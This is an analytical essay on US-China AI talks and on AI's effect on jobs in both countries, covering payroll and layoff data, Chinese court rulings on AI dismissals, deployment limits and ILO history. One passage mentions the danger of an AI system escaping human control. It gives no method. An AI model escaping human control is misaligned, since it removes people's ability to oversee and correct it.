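The state broadcaster's post of 30 August 2026, ahead of the September talks, set two conditions. The first was proof, before any "substantive" discussion, that the same safety, disclosure and audit rules applied to American companies. The second was that the parties jointly draw the line between security threats and technological competition. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that Yuyuantantian, the social media account behind the post, often signals official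 thinking, though its posts are not government documents.

Washington could not easily have met the first condition because it had no safety law specific to AI. The talks went ahead anyway, so Beijing either did not insist on the condition or did not consider a first meeting to be the "substantive" discussion it applied to.

In *“中国AI威胁论”*, Xie Hui (2026), a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, proposes a test for the second condition. Xie would judge a technology by how people use it, not by which country owns it. Xie complains that Western reports treat Chinese research on military humanoid robots as a threat even though the US Army is exploring such robots too.

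Xie's test works well for nuclear command, where the danger is the same in either country, but badly for a model like Mythos, which can repair a country's software or attack its rival's. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials fear such models as weapons and also question why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes. Washington can, with some justification, call the restriction a security measure, and Beijing can call it competition with some justification too.

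MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the dispute by keeping export controls, Chinese access to American models and the policy on downloadable models out of the talks. The governments may not be able to keep these issues separate from the talks. Xiao advised both sides in September to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but the US Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

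### Are such limits worth having?

Critics can object that governments agree to these norms because the norms require them to change little. If both countries already intended to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, the 2024 statement did not change their behaviour. It was also weak evidence of their intentions, because a government that had secretly automated its weapons would probably have made the same statement.

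Supporters reply that modest measures can matter in a crisis. Dong Ting, another of Xiao's co-authors, notes that one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. Leaders used the hotline set up in 1963 during three later wars, and it gave them time to think, though it settled no Cold War dispute. But a hotline lets leaders communicate during a crisis, which a declaration cannot do, so this reply supports Qi's proposal for checking anomalies more than it supports another presidential statement. A declaration is more useful as a standard for other countries. Sun would ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle and then take it to the United Nations.

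Outsiders can rarely verify that states follow these norms. This does little harm where states gain nothing by cheating, as with nuclear command in normal times. It is a serious weakness for autonomous weapons, where a state could gain by cheating and then claim that an officer had approved the attack. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think talks at least give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can learn about the United States in the same way, so both sides have reason to attend but also to reveal little.

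A more fundamental criticism is that the race itself can weaken the limits. Qi warns that AI could help a stronger state find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces. The weaker state might then want to launch faster, and its generals would be less convinced by the case for making an officer check each warning. Norms about use also apply only to what governments choose to do. They would not stop an AI system that had escaped human control, which is the danger behind the proposals to slow development.

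MacCarthy and Schonander can answer that exchanging methods for testing and controlling models reduces this danger too, and that the two governments do not trust each other enough for anything more ambitious. That may be enough if dangerous systems are a decade away, because small agreements could build the trust needed for larger ones. If Amodei is right to worry about the next six to twelve months, there is probably too little time to build that trust.

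These limits don't cover job losses, because a company can replace its accountants with AI without helping a terrorist or endangering a power station. Xiao and Sun both suggest discussing employment separately, and Xiao thinks it belongs to what may be the least politically sensitive group of topics. Officials could compare retraining schemes without revealing military secrets, but each government would still decide alone how fast its employers may automate.

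## Are AI job losses large and similar enough to be a shared problem?

Washington and Beijing would have a reason to coordinate on jobs if AI were putting many people out of work in both countries at about the same time. The evidence up to early December 2026 does not show that. American firms are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, but total employment has held up. China has far more young people out of work, but youth unemployment was already very high there before firms were widely using generative AI.

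### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

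Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people now hold 19 per cent fewer exposed jobs than they would if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 they held in 2022). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 per cent.

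Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent over the period, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Firms did not lose or dismiss young workers in those jobs any faster than other young workers. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help them do tasks themselves.

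The 19 per cent figure measures the employment gap between the exposed group and the other group, not the share of these young people who are out of work. Someone who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent.

Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so the main rival explanation is that demand for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. At firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. Further adjustments for interest rates and remote work left 8 points, with a margin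 of error of about 11 points, so the true figure could be zero.

They reply that AI may affect educated workers more, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. They also find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. They present the results as early warning signs, not proof that AI caused the decline. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring, but nobody yet knows by how much.

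### Studies that find little effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Their unemployment in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly from the previous four summers, either on its own or relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

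These results can fit with the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed in the household survey, but the payroll study would record one fewer young programmer. The survey also covers too few people to measure small groups precisely, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares industries instead of people. In official data up to early 2026, existing workplaces in the more exposed industries had not lost more jobs than those elsewhere in the same sector. The study also cites research by Bena, Bian and Giannetti, who found about 20 per cent more start-ups in the more exposed industries, along with growth in employment and wages. However, an industry average can hide a shift from junior to senior staff like the one in the payroll data.

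Beginners also face more competition from experienced workers. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that people with at least ten years' experience sent 30 per cent of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026. This could be because AI is displacing more senior workers, or because few firms are hiring anyone.

The US job figures are weak but do not look like mass displacement. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent because the labour force was also shrinking. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that it lost a million people in a year.

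In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics went further and called the November report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Pay does not quite support that view, since hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, and employers desperate for staff would usually raise wages faster than that.

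### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The figures that attract most public attention come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs and counts the cuts employers announce. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total for the first eleven months of 2026 at 692,510. Employers attributed 142,393 of these to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an increase of 160 per cent on the same months of 2025. With the figures to July from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), the year divides as follows:

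| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January to July** | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| **August to October** | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| **November** | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The share swings because a few large companies can dominate a month's count, not because AI became much worse at office work in August and then recovered in November. In November Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, so some of the jobs in the count may not disappear for years.

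The count also records only the reasons employers give. An executive whose sales are falling may prefer to blame automation when talking to investors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, considers AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. Undercounting is at least as likely, because a firm that stops recruiting juniors has no job cuts to announce. The figures are therefore a poor measure of AI's total effect.

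Even taken at face value, AI-attributed job cuts are small for a country the size of the United States. Eleven months of them equal about two months of net job growth at 2026's slow average pace, and total announced cuts were 41 per cent lower than a year earlier. But the mix of companies blaming AI has changed, and in November it included consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, more than in November 2008 and the most on record.

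ADP's own monthly tracker offers one hint of a wider decline. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in AI-exposed occupations contracted in June. One month is not a trend, but several such months in a row would be much better evidence of displacement than the layoff announcements.

### Youth unemployment in China

Reports of Chinese youth unemployment differ partly because they refer to different ages. The widely reported rate covers people aged 16 to 24 in towns and cities who are not students. The rate for those aged 25 to 29 is less than half as high.

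| 2026 | Ages 16–24 | Ages 25–29 | Ages 30–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July** | 17.9% | 7.2% | 3.9% |
| **August** | 18.9% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| **September** | 18.0% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| **October** | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.9% |

The August figures come from *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026), the September figures from *【中國經濟】9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (Now財經台, 2026), and the October figures from *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (钛媒体, 2026).

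Youth unemployment varies with the season, jumping each August when new graduates start looking for work and then declining. It was also 18.9 per cent in August 2025, and had fallen to 16.9 per cent by March 2026. The rise between March and August is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect. Comparing one August with the next is better, and shows no change in youth unemployment. The urban rate for all ages did not change either, averaging 5.2 per cent over the first ten months of both years, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). The government's target is about 5.5 per cent.

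China's youth unemployment was also high before AI could have caused much of it. Stephen G., in *China on AI Job Loss*, notes that the rate reached 21.3 per cent in mid-2023, nearly double its 2019 level. The government then suspended publication and later resumed with a method that excludes students, so the 2023 figure is not directly comparable with today's. In mid-2023, ChatGPT was only about seven months old, and few Chinese employers could have replaced many workers with anything like it. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, blames weak private-sector hiring and the property slump, among other things. A surge of new graduates also increased competition for jobs.

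AI could still be adding to the damage. China's monthly unemployment figures can't confirm or rule this out, because they are broken down by age but not by occupation. Researchers can't use them to check whether young accountants are doing worse than young nurses, which is the comparison at the centre of the ADP study. Scanlon cites that American study to suggest that young Chinese workers may be an early warning too, but American payroll data can't show what is happening in China. If AI were replacing junior staff in China while the rest of the economy improved, the two effects could cancel out and leave the youth unemployment rate unchanged.

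### How the two labour markets differ

The same AI system can cause different trouble in each country, because the laws, the jobs and the politics are different.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismissal** | Most employers need no reason | Employers need a legal ground, and adopting AI has not counted as one in recent rulings |
| **Income support** | State unemployment insurance, in most states for up to 26 weeks | Unemployment insurance for up to 24 months, but few gig workers qualify |
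| **Jobs thought most at risk** | Office work | Driving, delivery and service work, as well as office work |
| **Supply of workers** | Shrinking, with almost no net immigration | Shrinking as the population ages |
| **Political danger** | Losing elections | Protests, and doubts about the party's right to rule |

Stephen G. points out that Chinese firms get round the country's seemingly much stronger dismissal law by using short-term contracts and agency workers, and by leaving posts empty when someone quits. Many dismissed workers also avoid arbitration because they fear a record of it will put off future employers. If Chinese firms respond to AI as American ones have, by hiring fewer beginners, dismissal law will do little for the people most affected, and it could make firms more reluctant to recruit. In both countries, graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment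 insurance either.

China, unlike the United States, can cushion job losses through state-owned companies, which can hire people they do not strictly need. Some regions require that at least half of these companies' new recruits be recent graduates. Helen Qiao, an economist at Bank of America, expects this to spare Chinese graduates some of the disruption their American counterparts face. But the jobs may not last. In 2023 research cited by Stephen G., government subsidies raised employment when firms received them, but the gains reversed a year later.

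Money is another constraint. When China closed coal mines between 2016 and 2020, the central government committed 100 billion yuan, or about 77,000 yuan per worker, to support an estimated 1.3 million displaced workers. It expected local governments to contribute similar sums. Many of these governments are now deeply in debt and pay their own staff late.

The two countries also differ in which jobs are at risk. In the ADP sample, which leans towards occupations exposed to AI, 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Stephen G. thinks low-wage workers could be the most vulnerable in China, where robots already serve food and deliver room service, and robotaxis and delivery drones threaten some of the country's 200 million gig workers. Low wages also slow automation. One clothing manufacturer left an automated line idle because it cost too much to start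 up and experienced workers made better clothes.

Ageing eases the problem in both countries, because a shrinking workforce needs fewer new jobs. It also gives each government a reason to want automation. But a shortage of care workers does not help an accountant who loses their job and cannot or will not retrain.

Unemployment is probably more dangerous for Beijing, because Chinese voters cannot replace a failed government without changing the political system. Scanlon describes a tacit bargain in which people accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards. Local officials therefore take complaints seriously. In field experiments, Chinese local governments answered 36 per cent of queries, compared with 22 per cent for American ones. After taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against Baidu's robotaxis in 2024, the authorities froze approvals for new vehicles for several months.

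### American policy after the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. Darrell West of Brookings told Xinhua that they would probably propose job incentives and pass laws to expand education and training. Clay Ramsay, a researcher at the University of Maryland, expects them to focus instead on making prices more predictable, especially for imported parts, so that employers are less afraid to hire. Neither forecast includes slowing AI deployment.

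President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, so the most likely measures are those the administration already favours. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the Labor Department to use existing funds to rapidly retrain workers displaced by AI. Training therefore has some support in both parties. An automation tax would be much harder to enact, since the administration describes slow adoption in the same plan as a problem to overcome.

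Better information is another area of possible agreement. In November 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. It would replace Challenger's count of press announcements with compulsory reports, although companies would still decide what to call an AI layoff. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the new Congress meets.

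U.S. states can act without waiting for the federal government. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed to it. States also run unemployment insurance, so widespread job losses would strain their funds early. But states compete for employers. If only one state taxed automation, some firms would leave, as they would if only one country did, and moving to another state is easier than moving abroad.

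Chinese proposals are largely similar. Liu Qingfeng, who heads the AI company iFlytek, has called for special insurance against AI unemployment and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. Lü Guoquan, a senior official of the national trade union federation, pointed to foreign practices that China could copy, including a ban on replacing more than 30 per cent of the workers in any one position and an extra tax of 0.5 to 3 per cent to pay for unemployment benefits. The economist Cai Fang wants the government to explore a universal basic income and to subsidise work that people value for its own sake, such as the performing arts. Neither country has made its policies depend on what the other does.

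### Public opinion

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64 per cent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years. Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos surveys mainly urban and educated people in China, so the true difference may be smaller.

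People can like AI and still worry about work. A 2025 survey by China's central bank found sentiment about employment at a record low, according to Scanlon, though people had many reasons for that besides AI. American voters may therefore push their government to restrain AI itself, while the Chinese public may mostly want the government to provide jobs, by whatever means.

### Would one country's losses hurt the other?

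Both countries have young people who cannot get a first job, but the two governments don't need to solve this problem together. Each can pay for training or hire graduates whatever the other does, so a treaty would add little.

The case for coordination would be stronger if American layoffs damaged China, or the reverse. The most obvious channel is lost spending, but very little of that loss would cross between the two countries. Suppose a million Americans lose work and each spends $30,000 a year less. If 1.5 per cent of that money would have gone on Chinese goods, in line with the ratio of Chinese imports to American output, Chinese producers would lose $450 million a year, or about 0.002 per cent of China's output. Counting goods that reach American shops through Vietnam or Mexico would raise the figure, but not enough to change a government's policy. Only job losses large enough to cause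 a deep recession would do that, because recessions also spread through banks and investment.

Competition for markets can do more damage, but it sets China and the United States against each other. If Chinese households lose income and buy less, Chinese factories have more to sell abroad, which hurts American manufacturers. Wu Hong, an adviser at the Communication University of China, told Stephen G. that Western countries might use AI and robots to bring production home, which would weaken China's advantage in skilled factory labour. American politicians would call the return of production a success even if the new factories employed very few people.

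A joint limit on the pace of deployment would also have different effects in the United States and China. Limiting office AI would mostly affect the kind of jobs Americans worry about losing, while limiting robotaxis and delivery drones would do more for China's gig workers. The governments could still trade one limit for the other, but each would give up something different, and neither can yet measure how many jobs the deal would save.

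China and the United States most clearly share an interest in measuring AI job losses, because neither government can yet tell how much of its youth employment problem AI is causing. If China ran the early-warning system that Liu proposes, in which firms that use a lot of AI would report the jobs it replaces, American officials could learn from the results. Chinese officials could use the ADP study's method on their own payroll records. Neither side would give up any military or commercial advantage by exchanging such methods. The exchange would not slow automation, though, and a government that wanted to slow it would still have to judge whether its rival would pull ahead.

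## Does a state that deploys AI more slowly fall behind?

China is a partial test because its government promotes AI across the economy but slows some uses of it to protect jobs, without any agreement with Washington. Beijing would have good reason not to do this if slower deployment always gave a rival a serious advantage. The test covers only deployment, since none of these measures limits the training of frontier models.

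### The October guidelines

On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council published guidelines on AI and employment. They contain 18 tasks in six areas: creating jobs through AI, making its adoption less harmful to workers, training, employment services, labour rights and social security, and risk monitoring. Many of the tasks promote AI. For example, eastern provinces are to develop the core of the industry, while central and western provinces take on related work such as data labelling.

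Two tasks could slow deployment. Under one, officials should favour AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and be cautious about its scope, intensity and pace in labour-intensive industries. Under the other, the General Office encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs.

The other task is to assess the risk that new AI projects pose to employment. If a project needs official review before it can enter a market and might cause heavy job losses, the reviewers should assess this risk at the same time. For all other projects, officials can choose the kind of assessment based on the circumstances.

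The General Office also wants government departments to pool their data on AI and jobs, survey which jobs AI creates and replaces, and prepare plans for a surge in unemployment. This follows the five-year employment plan of June 2026, in which the State Council made avoiding mass unemployment its bottom line.

Zhang Ying (2026) points out in *人工智能就业风险审查*, a legal commentary, that the guidelines are neither a law nor an administrative regulation. They direct officials but create no new duties for companies. They also don't define heavy job losses, explain how to assess the risk or set penalties.

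| Measure | Who is supposed to act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| **Caution over AI in labour-intensive industries** | Ministries and local governments | An instruction without a numerical limit |
| **Job-risk assessment of new projects** | Officials who review market access | An instruction without a method or threshold |
| **Advance notice and help with a new job** | Companies | Encouragement only |
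| **Limits on dismissal** | Companies | Binding, under existing labour law |

Zhang Ying expects ministries and local governments to issue more detailed rules within one or two years. Those rules could make the assessments a serious obstacle for some projects. For now, much depends on how individual officials use their discretion.

### When AI takes over a job

The binding limits come from Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law. It lets an employer dismiss a worker with severance pay and thirty days' notice, or a month's pay instead of notice, if three conditions are met:

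1. The circumstances on which the contract was based have changed in a major way.
2. The change has made the contract impossible to perform.
3. The employer and the worker have discussed new terms and failed to agree.

An employer that dismisses a worker on this ground without meeting the conditions owes double the normal severance. Courts and arbitrators in several cities have ruled on whether replacing a worker with AI qualifies.

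In the Beijing case, a man named Liu had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in 2024, abolished his department and dismissed him that December, according to L&E Global's *China* (2026), a bulletin from an alliance of employment law firms. The arbitrators held that a major change must be one the employer could neither foresee nor resist, such as a natural disaster. Because this employer had chosen to adopt AI, they ruled, it could not pass the risk on to Liu, and two courts agreed. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that the company could not show it had properly discussed new terms with him.

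In Hangzhou, a worker named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month supervising checks on the output of language models. When AI took over the checking, the company offered him a job at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. A court noted that the company was not shrinking or in difficulty, and found that nothing made it impossible to continue the contract. Zhou received more than 260,000 yuan.

Chinese judges have not banned all layoffs on AI grounds, although the headline of Swezey's *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (2026) suggests a general ban. 千龙网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026) reports that in a similar case in Guangzhou, Judge Chen Shiyuan said the legality of such a layoff depends on the job and the industry. The employer had dismissed a graphic designer named Wei and claimed to have offered him a broader design role. It could not prove the offer,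 and Chen took the claim itself as a sign that the company still needed designers.

| City | Job | What the employer offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beijing** | Map-data collector | No proven discussion of new terms | Unlawful |
| **Hangzhou** | Supervisor of AI quality checks | Another post at 40 per cent less pay | Unlawful |
| **Guangzhou** | Graphic designer | Talks about severance only | Unlawful |
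| **Yantai** | Cashier | No other post | Unlawful |
| **Shanghai** | Data analyst | A post with equal rank and pay, and training | Lawful |

The Yantai ruling, reported in November 2026 by the local news site 水母网, shows that judges look closely at the talks. The company had decided before the talks began that the cashier was unsuitable for its vacant posts, and its trade union objected to the dismissal. The court awarded 78,000 yuan on top of the severance already paid.

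In the Shanghai case, a retailer dismissed an analyst in 2017 after its new store-management software removed most of the analyst's manual work. The court accepted this as a major change in circumstances. Under the Beijing reasoning, the retailer would probably have lost, however good its offer, because it had chosen to install the software. L&E Global considers Shanghai slightly more lenient than other regions.

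### The price of an unlawful dismissal

The workers who won these cases received money, so an employer can treat compensation as a cost of replacing someone. Wei's employer had already paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of a month's notice. The court ordered it to pay another 35,000. The total is about nine months of his pay, which a company could recover within a year if AI did the same work for very little.

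Long-serving staff in China have more legal protection than new recruits because they cost more to dismiss. Severance is generally one month's pay for each year worked. At the double rate, Liu could expect about thirty months' pay after fifteen years, while someone dismissed after one year would get about two.

Employers can also avoid giving AI as the reason for a dismissal. Zhang Ying expects some to cite poor performance or a reorganisation, in which case a court will mainly examine whether they followed the correct procedure. A company that admits to replacing people with AI is then more likely to lose than one that disguises it. Often AI reduces the number of people needed for a job without eliminating it. If three people can do the work of ten, the employer can remove the other seven gradually without a dismissal that a court would find unlawful.

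Taylor Wessing notes that employers can also legally agree a departure with the worker, or make redundancies under a separate article that lists major technological innovation among its grounds. Eli Friedman of Cornell University, quoted in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), says the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

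The rulings may still change what employers do. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, says in The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* that people are far more willing to go to court now that a model case exists. But Zhou won his case and more than a year later had not found a comparable job.

### Robotaxis and delivery robots

Officials can restrain deployment more directly when a company needs their permission. Scanlon reports that when the authorities froze approvals for new Baidu robotaxis after the Wuhan drivers' petition, they also delayed the service's expansion into other cities. The freeze, in the second half of 2024, slowed the service but did not end it.

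The evidence on delivery robots is thinner. One industry representative told Scanlon in November 2025 that Meituan, China's largest food-delivery company, had limited its use of autonomous vehicles because the government wanted to protect its millions of couriers. Nvidia's promotional material, cited by The Star, puts Meituan's robot deliveries in Shanghai at more than 1,000 meals a day. That is the work of about 33 couriers if each delivers 30 meals a day. Such a small number is consistent with Scanlon's account, but also with robots still being too expensive or unreliable to use widely.

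These measures give couriers more time, which helps only if they have other work to go to. In June 2026 the retailer JD.com announced a plan to send 700,000 front-line workers to vocational schools to learn robot maintenance and repair. Zhang Ying estimates the number of robot-maintenance jobs at about 10,000, or one for every 70 workers JD.com plans to train.

### Cai Fang's alternative

The labour economist Cai Fang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025) that using less labour is only one way to raise productivity, and that productivity is not the only purpose of innovation. Cai wants law and policy to steer developers away from aiming to replace workers.

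Suppose ten people make 100 units a day, and AI lets each person make 12.5 instead of 10. Their employer can keep output at 100 and employ eight people, or keep all ten and make 125. Productivity is the same in both cases. The employer will prefer to expand only if it can sell the extra units at a worthwhile price.

At the 2026 Bund Summit, a conference in Shanghai, Cai called for China to develop sectors where productivity is low but demand is elastic, such as services, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Demand is elastic when lower prices attract many more customers. If AI cuts both the labour needed for a service and its price by 10 per cent, and sales rise by 20 per cent, the provider needs 8 per cent more staff. If sales rise by only 5 per cent, it needs 5.5 per cent fewer.

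According to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, Cai also worries about an "AI divide" between the people who create AI and the traditional firms and workers who struggle to use it. Narrowing that divide would speed up deployment and could raise productivity without layoffs.

Some of Cai's other proposals would cost more. Along with a universal basic income and support for the performing arts, Cai suggests subsidising businesses with "nostalgic value", such as physical bookshops. A government could reasonably decide that people value these jobs enough to justify the expense, but keeping them would reduce output somewhat, which is a real disadvantage in a military rivalry.

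### What adoption figures can show

Official figures on AI use by Chinese firms differ widely. More than 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). But *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026), another Xinhua report, puts adoption above 80 per cent in "key industries", which it does not define. The second figure may cover different industries or count much lighter use of AI. The AI Plus targets do not help explain the gap, since they refer to AI agents and devices.

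Michigan Public reports that the scale of AI adoption by firms in China "far outpaces" that of firms in America, but gives no numbers. If that is right, it counts against the idea that job protection has left China behind, though China might have moved even faster without it.

Adoption rates are also a poor measure of productivity, because a factory that uses a chatbot to draft emails and one that has reorganised its production around AI can both count as adopters. The 30 per cent figure cannot show whether Liu's case, the Hangzhou ruling or the October guidelines slowed adoption, because it is for the end of 2025. Beijing publicised Liu's case that same month, and the ruling and guidelines came later.

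Comparing Chinese cities could provide better evidence. If the strict rulings hold firms back, similar companies should automate more slowly and produce less per worker in Beijing than in Shanghai, where judges seem more lenient. Researchers would need to measure how the gap changed after the rulings, since the two cities differ in many other ways.

Until someone makes such a comparison, the size of the payments gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose a company illegally dismisses a tenth of its staff and has to pay each one four extra months' wages, about what the Guangzhou court awarded. That adds roughly 3 per cent to its wage bill for one year. If the company keeps them on without useful work, its wage bill is 11 per cent higher every year than that of a rival that let them go. Job protection becomes a serious competitive burden only if it keeps unneeded workers in their posts, and the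 ways round the law make that less likely.

### Exports and local services

Slower AI deployment helps a rival mainly in industries where foreign firms can take the customers. If a Chinese chipmaker automates more slowly than its competitors, it may lose orders abroad, and the workers it was protecting may lose their jobs anyway. But restaurant meals in Shanghai have to be delivered locally, so keeping human couriers there gives American firms almost nothing.

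Much of China's policy follows this division. In its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes AI in industries such as semiconductors, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. Chinese factories already had more than two million robots in 2024. The clearest cases of restraint, by contrast, involve taxis and food delivery.

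Delaying automation in local services can cost a country less than it appears to. Suppose a courier makes deliveries worth 100 yuan, and a robot could make them using 40 yuan's worth of equipment and electricity. The country gains 60 yuan if the courier then finds other work worth 100, but loses 40 if the courier stays unemployed, because it has spent 40 more on the same deliveries. The country therefore benefits only if displaced couriers have more than a 40 per cent chance of finding equally productive work. The delivery company will automate either way, because it saves the courier's wage. With so many young Chinese people out of work, delay may cost little now, but it would cost more if jobs became plentiful.

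Local services still matter to national power, because governments tax them and exporters rely on them. Suppose a state restrains AI in services that make up 5 per cent of its economy, and AI would have raised their output by a fifth. The state would forgo 1 per cent of national output, which even a committed rival could probably tolerate. If the same restraint covered half the economy, the state would forgo 10 per cent.

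Robotaxis are harder to classify because taxi rides are local, but a company can sell the technology abroad after improving it on streets at home. A long freeze in Chinese cities could therefore help American robotaxi companies win customers in other countries. The couriers' case is similar if delivery robots become a major export.

Labour-intensive factories are the hardest case for Beijing, because a clothing factory, for example, can employ thousands of people and lose its orders to a cheaper producer abroad. The October guidelines call for caution in labour-intensive industries and do not exempt exporters, while the State Council's AI Plus opinions of 2025 had already called for a suitable level of automation in manufacturing, according to Geopolitechs. How strictly officials apply the guidelines to these factories will be a better test of Beijing's willingness to accept a loss of competitiveness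 than how they treat food delivery.

### Could the restraint last?

China's actions show that a government can restrain some AI deployment during a rivalry without waiting for its rival to do the same. If American cities limited robotaxis to protect their own drivers, both countries would be restraining some deployment without having agreed to.

China can deploy AI slowly in local services without losing customers to America, but a Chinese company that stopped training frontier models would give its American competitors time to extend their lead. Couriers can keep their jobs while Chinese companies train more powerful models, and the General Office also wants state investment funds to support AI companies.

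Even the restraint on deployment could weaken if American productivity pulled ahead. The guidelines set no numerical limits, so officials could allow faster automation without revising them. Friedman doubts that a government can set out to dominate AI and then object when companies use it to replace workers. Under Ding's theory, small delays in many industries could add up over decades, which gives Beijing another reason to worry.

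But better AI would also threaten more Chinese jobs, and the party fears unrest as well as American power. Beijing would most likely loosen its limits first in export industries, where delay does the most harm, and keep them longest in services such as taxis and food delivery, where AI would displace many workers and foreign competition is weak.

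## What earlier coordination of labour and tax policy between competitors shows

Long before AI, governments worried that rivals would undercut their labour standards. The Constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO), written in 1919, states in its preamble that any nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour is "an obstacle in the way of other ..." that want to improve their own.

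The ILO brings together governments, employers and trade unions to draft conventions, which are treaties on working conditions. The French, British and Italian delegations wanted its decisions to become national law automatically, but the founders settled on voluntary ratification, which lets each state decide whether a convention will bind it. A state that ratified a convention had to write it into national law and report on progress. If it failed to do so, other members could in principle take economic measures against it. The ILO could not put this pressure on states that never ratified, even if they undercut those that did.

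### The eight-hour day

Delegations from 40 countries met in Washington in late 1919. The first convention they adopted, the ILO's *International Labor Convention (No. 1) Limiting the Hours of Work* (1919), limited work in mines, factories, construction and transport to eight hours a day and 48 a week. It exempted managers and let shift workers average their hours over three weeks. Governments could allow overtime in busy periods if workers were paid at least 25 per cent extra, and could suspend the rules in a war or national emergency.

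Poorer competitors got more lenient terms. The limit was 57 hours a week for most Japanese industry and 60 for British India, while China was exempt. This made it easier for them to join but preserved much of the difference in hours that richer countries feared. An Indian mill could comply while working its staff 25 per cent longer than a Belgian one.

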